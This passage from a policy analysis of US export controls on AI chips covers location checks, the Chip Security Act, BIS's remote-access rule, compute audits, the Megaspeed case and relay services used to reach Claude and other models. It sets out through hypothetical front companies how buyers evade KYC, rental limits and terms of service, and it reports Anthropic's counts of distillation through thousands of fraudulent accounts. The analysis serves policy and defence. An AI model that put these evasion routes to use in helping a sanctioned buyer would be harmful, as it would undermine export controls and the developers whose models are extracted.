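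The new requirement is therefore more useful than it looks from the total, if Nvidia enforces it. But Nvidia has given no start date and hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't announced any penalties either. As worded, the requirement would apply to Brook if it claimed to be a neocloud, but apparently not if it said it wanted the servers for its own research.

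### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require every seller to make some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding it to the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to release and pass the defence bill's final text, but it has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

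The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion. The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and pings as options.

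These would differ greatly in strength. A company attestation is another signed statement, so it adds little to what Brook has already given the manufacturer. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls the inspections "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare.

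The main argument for a mandate is that voluntary checks miss the customers who matter most. A seller that insists on tracking may also lose business to one that doesn't, unless the rule applies to both. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues for making location checks standard practice. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, emphasises that companies would bear the burden of proof, which helps because BIS doesn't have the staff to inspect every data centre.

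Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* in October that the diversion found so far was negligible, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, unless Nvidia counts only confirmed cases.

#### Can companies do it, and at what cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that it thinks location checks are feasible, at least for newer chips.

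The cost also looks manageable. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, found in September that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options. A network of landmarks would cost up to $12.5 million a year, and each additional chip would add very little. Inspection costs rise with the number of chips. At Grunewald's estimated rate for private auditors, inspecting ten million chips would cost $25 million a year.

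Delays may bother honest customers more than the price. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, complained that the November export rule added another layer of compliance for properly vetted buyers. But he was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those buyers get approval. Location checks could reduce the burden on such firms if BIS accepted them as a reason to grant licences faster, but would add to it if BIS simply required them on top of everything else.

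#### Security and trust

Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let somebody disable the chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill can't be read as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A ping only has to establish which chip is answering and how quickly.

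This answers the objection to the bill as written, but customers may reasonably worry about later requirements. Foster plans to propose requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report that made an early case for delay checks, says regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places. A buyer in a friendly country could conclude that American officials could eventually switch off its data centre.

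Privacy is easier to protect. The measurement is too coarse to reveal much beyond the data centre's region, which the owner has usually already told the seller. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design that reveals even less, in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia much more than location data, including data on the condition of the chips, so a customer could accept a location check and still object to Fleet Intelligence.

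China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which the company denies. The suspicion has some basis. heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments. Nvidia responded to earlier tracking proposals by saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Unlike a hidden tracker, an openly documented check is something customers could examine and independent experts could test for flaws. This may not persuade Beijing, but Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China. It therefore has less to lose there than it did a year ago, and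 the opinion of buyers in places like Malaysia matters more.

None of these checks can recover a diverted chip. If BIS learned that Brook's servers were in Shanghai, it could put Brook on the Entity List, refuse further licences and refer the case to prosecutors, but under the bill nobody could turn the servers off. The checks also wouldn't catch Brook if it left the servers in Kuala Lumpur and let Lantern use them over the internet.

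## Does rented computing have the same gap?

Lantern can get the computing it wants from AI servers without owning any. Cloud companies install chips in a data centre and rent them out. The tenant logs in over a network, uploads its software and data, and downloads the results. Using chips in another country this way, without taking possession of them, is called remote access. The chips never leave the building, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and a location check would correctly show that they are in Kuala Lumpur.

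Until November 2026, renting chips was an easier way around the controls than buying them, because a Chinese company could usually rent them abroad in its own name. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 restricts large rentals of this kind, so companies like Lantern now have a reason to rent through someone else.

### What the law covered before November 2026

The EAR control exports of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export of any of these, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the customer anything the EAR control.

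In October 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sold to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. Some exporters later doubted that the requirement still applied, because BIS had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it never enforced. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement was still in force. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could apparently rent the same chips in someone else's data centre without one.

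Many Chinese customers rented AI chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres opened there to serve Chinese customers. It adds that some of the chips were probably smuggled onwards, but questions the need for smuggling when renting seemed to be legal. The main exception was training AI models for weapons or military intelligence, which BIS had warned could require a licence.

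### Earlier proposals to check tenants

Several years earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing, keep records on them and report the risky ones. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much each customer uses and suspend access at any time. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that providers already hold enough information, without reading a customer's data, to estimate how much computing the customer has used and judge whether it was for training a large model or running a finished one.

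The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. BIS (2024) explained that foreign hackers were using rented American servers. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and the proposed rule appears never to have been made final.

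Congress considered a different approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to chips. The House passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

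### How much a data centre may rent out

The November rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These companies are called "covered companies" below. The rule doesn't depend on the Entity List, so if Lantern is headquartered in China, the rule applies to it as it does to any other Chinese company.

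An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides covered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or will do so. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power:

$$\text{TPP}=2\times r\times b$$

Here $r$ is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and $b$ is the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2\times495\times16$, or roughly 16,000. National Law Review calculates how much hardware it takes to pass the limit.

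| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 (95 servers of eight) |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit for the industry. At the price of the 27 servers in the Greg Lui case, 95 servers would cost about $27 million. They would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS had earlier advised exporters to scrutinise a data centre more closely. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new limit will also allow fewer chips as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it.

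### Linked data centres

A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between connected sites. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which use a network to share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The link can be physical or digital.

Suppose that an honest Malaysian cloud company called Canal rents Lantern 500 H100s near Kuala Lumpur and 400 in Johor, in the south of the country. At 16,000 TPP per chip, the figures are:

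| | Chips | TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur alone | 500 | 8.0 million | No |
| Johor alone | 400 | 6.4 million | No |
| Both sites, if linked | 900 | 14.4 million | Yes |

The two sites are clearly linked if Canal's software moves jobs between them and keeps copies of the data at both, and probably not linked if they have separate networks and accounts. It is less clear whether they are linked if customers can start a job at either site from the same web page but each job stays where it started. A company that exports servers to Canal would have to ask how Canal's network works, which a sales department wouldn't normally know.

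The limit applies to the total the data centre provides to all covered companies. If Lantern rented only the 500 chips in Kuala Lumpur and an unrelated Chinese company rented 400 at the same site, the total would again be 14.4 million TPP. Canal can add these up because both companies are its customers. But if Lantern rented 500 chips from each of ten unrelated providers, it would have 80 million TPP, and each provider would know of only 8 million. Ten separate clusters are much less useful than one large cluster for training a big model, but they would be adequate for smaller experiments or for running finished models.

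### Who is behind the tenant

The exporter must obtain information on the data centre's KYC checks of its tenants and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks should establish whether any tenant is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

The ownership inquiry has no minimum percentage, unlike the 50% test in the suspended Affiliates Rule, so Canal's checks should pick up a 20% Chinese shareholder in one of its tenants. That shareholding doesn't automatically make the tenant a covered company, since the licence requirement refers to the tenant's headquarters and ultimate parent. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may count a company that controls the tenant as its parent, even if that company's stake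 is small. Canal would therefore be wise to check who controls each tenant as well as who owns its shares.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a Japanese company rents chips from Canal to train a model for Lantern, or supplies Lantern with a model, the computing can count as provided "for" Lantern. The exporter sells to Canal, which rents to the Japanese company, which works for Lantern, so the exporter is three steps away from the company that benefits.

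If Canal can't or won't answer the exporter's questions, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. But the presumption concerns missing answers, so it might not apply if one of Canal's tenants gives a false answer.

### Recommender systems and existing tenants

The licence requirement doesn't apply to computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products a shop's website displays or which videos a social network plays next. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations.

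This could let a large Chinese retailer keep thousands of rented chips. It also makes whether the rental is legal depend on what the chips are used for, which is the hardest thing for a provider to check. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. If Canal starts renting more than the permitted amount to covered companies next year, BIS will treat the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, although the chips haven't moved. Canal needs that licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Exporters that ship chips without a licence have to warn the recipient about this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

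Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't define "significant", though it probably means more than 12 million TPP. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre that continues without a licence may face restrictions on future exports. That would be a serious threat to a company that expects to buy new chips every year or two.

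### Licences by destination

The licences that the same rule requires for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil don't depend on who the tenants are. BIS will decide case by case, considering how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt only if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and everyone involved in the sale. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia with less delay than Canal.

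The United Arab Emirates faces looser export rules. In July 2026, BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) announced that the country's government and certain approved companies could receive advanced chips without a licence. Others need one, but BIS presumes it will approve their applications. Neither this approval nor the American exemption covers renting to Chinese companies. The 12 million limit applies to data centres in every foreign country, including those that American companies run.

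### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law lets BIS impose the whole rule. BIS had advised for years that computing services were outside the EAR, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. The legal basis is stronger when the rule restricts the export of a chip because of how the recipient will use it, as BIS has long done for weapons, than when a chip stays in a data center in Johor and only the tenant changes.

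BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the rule always covered chips for a data centre where a covered company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing. It advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. The reading is plausible, since chips for a data centre built for one Chinese tenant are, in the ordinary sense, for that tenant. But companies had relied on BIS's published advice that renting was not an export, and a court might not let BIS punish them for doing so.

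The 50% reading matters because Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within both limits. Those 4,900 chips have about six and a half times the TPP that the November rule permits.

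### How the gaps compare with those for goods

Lantern can no longer rent 900 linked chips from Canal in its own name unless Canal gets a licence, but Lantern could ask Brook to rent them. Brook has no Chinese owner and says it is developing its own AI model. Canal's screening would clear Brook for the same reasons the server manufacturer's screening did. Canal would then truthfully tell its chip supplier that it had found no covered company among its tenants.

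Renting computing is in some ways easier for Brook than buying servers. It needs no freight forwarder, warehouse or customs declaration, and it can start with a month's rent instead of the price of the servers. It can pass the computing on by giving Lantern a password. Investigators uncovered several of the smuggling schemes by stopping a shipment or watching a warehouse, which they can't do when the computing is rented.

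But Canal has a large advantage over a company that sells servers, because its relationship with the customer continues. Brook has to pay every month and someone has to log in every day. Canal can see how many chips Brook uses, when it uses them and where the connections appear to come from. If Brook's two employees suddenly keep 900 chips busy around the clock, Canal can ask what they are doing and cut Brook off within minutes if the answer doesn't satisfy it. A manufacturer that discovers the truth after delivery can't recover its servers.

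Canal usually can't see the work itself. Tenants expect their data and software to be private, and an honest pharmaceutical company would not want its cloud provider reading its research. The measurements that Heim and colleagues describe might show that Brook is training a large model, but not who will receive it. The connections might not help either, because Lantern's engineers could work through Brook's own computers.

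There may also be several companies between the chips and the user. The firm that owns the building often rents space to another firm that owns the servers, which may rent them to a reseller with customers of its own. Each sees only the next company in the chain. The November rule deals with this by imposing liability on everyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, but that gives the building's owner no more information about who is logging in.

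One gap is in the United States. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover American data centres, because chips installed there have never been exported. Lantern could rent from one without triggering the 12 million limit, although other restrictions, such as those on weapons work, might still apply. The January 2024 proposal would at least have made the American provider verify Lantern's identity.

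### Auditing how much each tenant used

Avellar and Grunewald proposed compute provisioning audits in 2026, before BIS issued the rule. A cloud provider would calculate how much computing each large customer had used and report it to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The provider starts with its records of which chips it assigned to whom, its bills, and measurements such as power consumption. For each customer it then calculates

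$$C=P\times u\times t\times n$$

where $P$ is the peak number of operations per second for one chip, $u$ is the share of that peak the customer actually achieved, $t$ is the time in seconds and $n$ is the number of chips. If the provider can't measure $u$, it can use a standard assumption or estimate it from the power the chips drew. Finally, it checks the total for all customers against the hours it billed.

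Suppose Brook rents 750 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and Brook achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is $10^{15}\times0.4\times7.8\times10^{6}\times750$, or about $2.3\times10^{24}$ operations. Renting 9,000 chips for seven and a half days would give the same total.

The November rule would treat these two rentals differently if Brook were a covered company. The first stays at about 12 million TPP, while the second reaches 144 million. TPP measures the capacity a tenant has at one time, but the proposed audit measures work done over a period. An auditor checking compliance with the rule would therefore need the highest number of chips the tenant had at once. The provider's allocation records should contain this too, so adapting the proposal looks fairly easy.

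A limit on capacity alone would let a tenant do a lot of work over time. At the same 40%, 750 chips running for a year would do more than $9\times10^{24}$ operations. A limit on total work would require BIS to add up usage over months, and a tenant might exceed it long before anyone noticed, so the two limits would work better together.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "medium". They think the audits would probably need the information-sharing platform they suggest for cloud providers, because a customer could spread its work across several providers. That platform would raise the same problems as sharing refusals among server sellers. Avellar and Grunewald would also limit the audits to heavy users in risky countries, because usage records can reveal a lot about a customer's business.

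The audit measures how much computing an account used, and the account is in Brook's name. The audit would be most useful for catching a provider that rents openly to Lantern and understates the amount. Even then, most of the records come from the provider, so an auditor should compare them with records that are harder for the provider to alter, such as the electricity company's bills. To catch Brook, an auditor would also have to check whether a firm like Brook could plausibly need, or afford, that much computing.

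### Megaspeed

The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. It installs its Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia and rents out the computing. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that subsidiaries of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and that Alibaba is its largest customer.

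The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which has produced no charges.

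One of the two questions for investigators is whether all the chips are still where they should be. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies that any occurred. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's chips had left the country, but his trade ministry was still checking customs records and denied that it had cleared the company. Epoch AI's count left some 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a full inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

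An inventory can show whether all the chips are in their racks, but not who has been using them. If they are all there and Alibaba rented some of them, Megaspeed did what many companies in the region understood to be legal. But if Alibaba used more than half of a data centre's computing, sales of chips for that data centre broke the 2023 rule as BIS now reads it. The reports call Alibaba the largest customer but don't give its share, which could be well under half.

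Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. Nvidia said that the company had no Chinese shareholders and was owned and run entirely outside China, while C4ADS found ultimate owners who might have ties to China. Under the November rule, Megaspeed's ownership could affect whether it is itself a covered company, and its suppliers would have to look into who owns it.

In November the US government blacklisted several of Megaspeed's affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A listing requires much less proof than a conviction, so it doesn't establish what happened to the chips.

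### The countries where the data centres are

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. People in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculates that in the worst case the new restrictions could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. The second finance minister played down the effect, saying that Western companies dominate the largest data centres and mostly use them for their own needs.

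Malaysia's government has said it will comply, but it lacks the information to do much checking. Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari wants clearer instructions on renting to third parties and has promised to pass them on to all 117 approved data-centre projects.

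Singapore says it knows exactly where the chips in its own data centres are. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to help American officials check them, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against firms that use the country to get round them. For a rented chip, BIS needs to know who is using it as well as where it is installed.

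BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing, which gives these governments a reason to cooperate. This may lead to more inspections, but it could also discourage a government from reporting problems it finds.

### Is it better to forbid renting or to watch it?

BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension" of the existing controls. If the United States won't let a Chinese company buy 5,000 chips because of what it might do with them, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chips across the border. The large House majority for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that both parties support this argument. But BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

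Cloud companies and their suppliers object mainly to the work involved. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on everyone from chip designers to data-centre operators. A large American cloud company already has staff who investigate customers, but for a firm of Canal's size, finding out who controls each tenant and whom the tenant works for could cost more than a small rental earns. Such a firm might turn away any customer with a Chinese shareholder, including many that the rule allows it to serve.

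A more basic objection to the rule is that renting leaves the chips under the provider's control. A provider can measure what a Chinese tenant uses and cut the tenant off in a crisis, which nobody can do with smuggled chips in Shanghai. If the rule makes renting harder, some companies may buy smuggled chips instead, and the United States will know less about what they are doing. Egan and Heim's proposal kept this advantage by checking and limiting tenants without banning them. BIS's rule partly keeps it too, because it allows rentals up to the limit and BIS considers applications for larger ones case by case. How much of the advantage remains will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

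The power to cut off a tenant is less useful once the tenant has finished training its AI model. A trained model is a set of files, and after Lantern downloads them, it can run the model on whatever chips it has at home.

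## Does access to AI models have the same gap?

Lantern could also use another company's model instead of training its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control and answer customers' requests over the internet. Businesses usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly to the model. Lantern could use such a model to write code or analyse documents. It could also save the answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

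Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). For most models, this restriction comes from the companies' own terms of service, not export law.

### Who sets the restriction

In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a model is closed if its developer doesn't publish them. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review. The control on weights would probably have done little about Lantern anyway, because someone can send a question to a model and get text back without the weights being exported.

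The government is known to have used export-control powers to restrict access to particular models only once. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had received a directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the directive to concern about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. That is understandable, because a single business account may be used by employees of many nationalities, or by software that sends requests without any person logging in. Access returned on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions.

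Since then, each company has again decided for itself whom to serve. Anthropic has the strictest published rule on ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership by a country the company doesn't serve, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. Unlike BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, the rule applies whether or not the owner is on a list.

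OpenAI and Google allow more access. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that, as of July 2026, OpenAI restricted access in China and Hong Kong but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its protections. Google permitted use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. The Financial Times had found that both supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three Chinese technology companies that the Pentagon lists as having likely military ties. Supplying them was legal, although OpenAI had suspended API users linked to Alibaba in June over suspected distillation. A Singapore subsidiary of Lantern might therefore buy openly from one American company while another barred it.

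### What private rules mean for enforcement

A manufacturer that ships servers to Lantern without a licence may have broken the EAR even if Brook deceived it, but an AI company that answers Lantern's questions has generally broken only its own policy. The AI company has no licence to apply for and no official to consult about a doubtful customer. It can't send anyone to prison, but it can close the account at once without proving anything in court.

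Lawsuits are also difficult. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance who says that American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. Feldman argues in the Lawfare article *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Washington already has the tools to pursue the resellers. The two views are compatible, since the government may be able to use fraud laws or sanctions where a company has only a contract with a customer who gave a false name. Congress is considering a more specific law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract model capabilities without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously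 in April 2026.

AI companies have a commercial reason to check, which server manufacturers mostly lack. A manufacturer earns the same from a server whether it stays in Kuala Lumpur or goes on to Shanghai. But if Lantern distils a model, Lantern may start competing with the model's developer. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report, argues that developers lose more from this competition than they earn from the requests. The incentive is weaker for cloud companies that offer other developers' models. They profit from a wide selection, and the big American ones also host models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

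### How a relay service works

A relay service is an intermediary that forwards customers' requests to an AI model through its own accounts. The customer's software sends a request to the relay's server, which is usually outside China. The server passes the request to the AI company as if it were the relay's own and sends back the answer. The Chinese name for these services translates as "transfer station".

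Suppose Brook is now a small software firm in Singapore with an account at an American AI company. Brook has an independent owner, so it passes even Anthropic's ownership rule. Lantern, some students in Shanghai and a programmer in Beijing all use Brook's account. The AI company has checked Brook but knows nothing about the others.

| | Brook buys servers for Lantern | Brook relays requests for Lantern |
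|---|---|---|
| Whom the supplier checks | Brook | Brook |
| Who uses the product | Lantern | Lantern and possibly many unrelated customers |
| What passes through Brook | Hardware, with freight and customs papers | Text, within seconds |
| What the supplier can observe later | Very little without an inspection or location check | The requests and answers, if Brook connects to it directly |
| What a refusal costs Brook | A large order, and perhaps the company's usefulness as a front | One account, which it may be able to replace |
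| What the supplier can take back | Nothing | Nothing, although it can refuse the next request |
| What Lantern pays | At least the normal price, and often more | Often far less than the normal price |
| The main rule broken | The EAR | The AI company's terms |

The weakness at the point of sale is the same in both columns. The AI company is better placed to monitor customers after the sale, because it handles each request itself. Canal, the cloud company in the earlier example, could see how many chips Brook was using but usually not what the chips were doing. An AI company can potentially examine the questions customers send as well as how much they use the model.

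The developer loses this advantage if Brook gets the model through another company. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's answers with the developer. Legitimate routing services, which give programmers one connection to many companies' models, put another company between the customer and the developer. CNAS points out that when a customer spreads its work over several of these routes, each company sees only part of it.

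Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the usual price for smuggled chips, because intermediaries charge for the risk they take. But in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) found relays charging about one yuan for access that officially costs a dollar, a discount of 70–90%. Fraud accounts for some of the discount. A relay may also make money by saving and selling its customers' conversations. The discount gives people a reason to use relays even where they could buy access directly, so lifting the ban on Chinese customers wouldn't necessarily end the trade.

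One account that Anthropic closed belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how one customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic would not have learned of the laboratory by verifying the account holder's identity.

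### Anthropic's two counts

The most detailed figures on disguised access to AI models come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

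Anthropic linked the accounts to these companies mainly through network addresses and the technical data attached to each request. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced some to individual DeepSeek researchers. The timing of the requests linked to MiniMax also matched the company's published product plans. Other firms in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. This is much stronger evidence than a high volume of requests from Singapore would be, although outsiders can't check the records.

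The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A server manufacturer can justify spending days investigating a $50 million order, but an AI company that spent one hour on each of 24,000 accounts would need about 12 years of one employee's working time.

The second count, in September, covered seven companies. Anthropic gave volumes for five of them over different periods, so the last column shows daily averages for easier comparison.

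| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

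These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may be due to better detection. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million more in the next 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

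Some exchanges did not produce answers for a model to copy. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their systems for developing models, and Zhipu's staff used it to clean and grade training data. The exchange counts are therefore a better measure of how much the companies used Claude than of how much they learned from it.

### When the relay is the AI company itself

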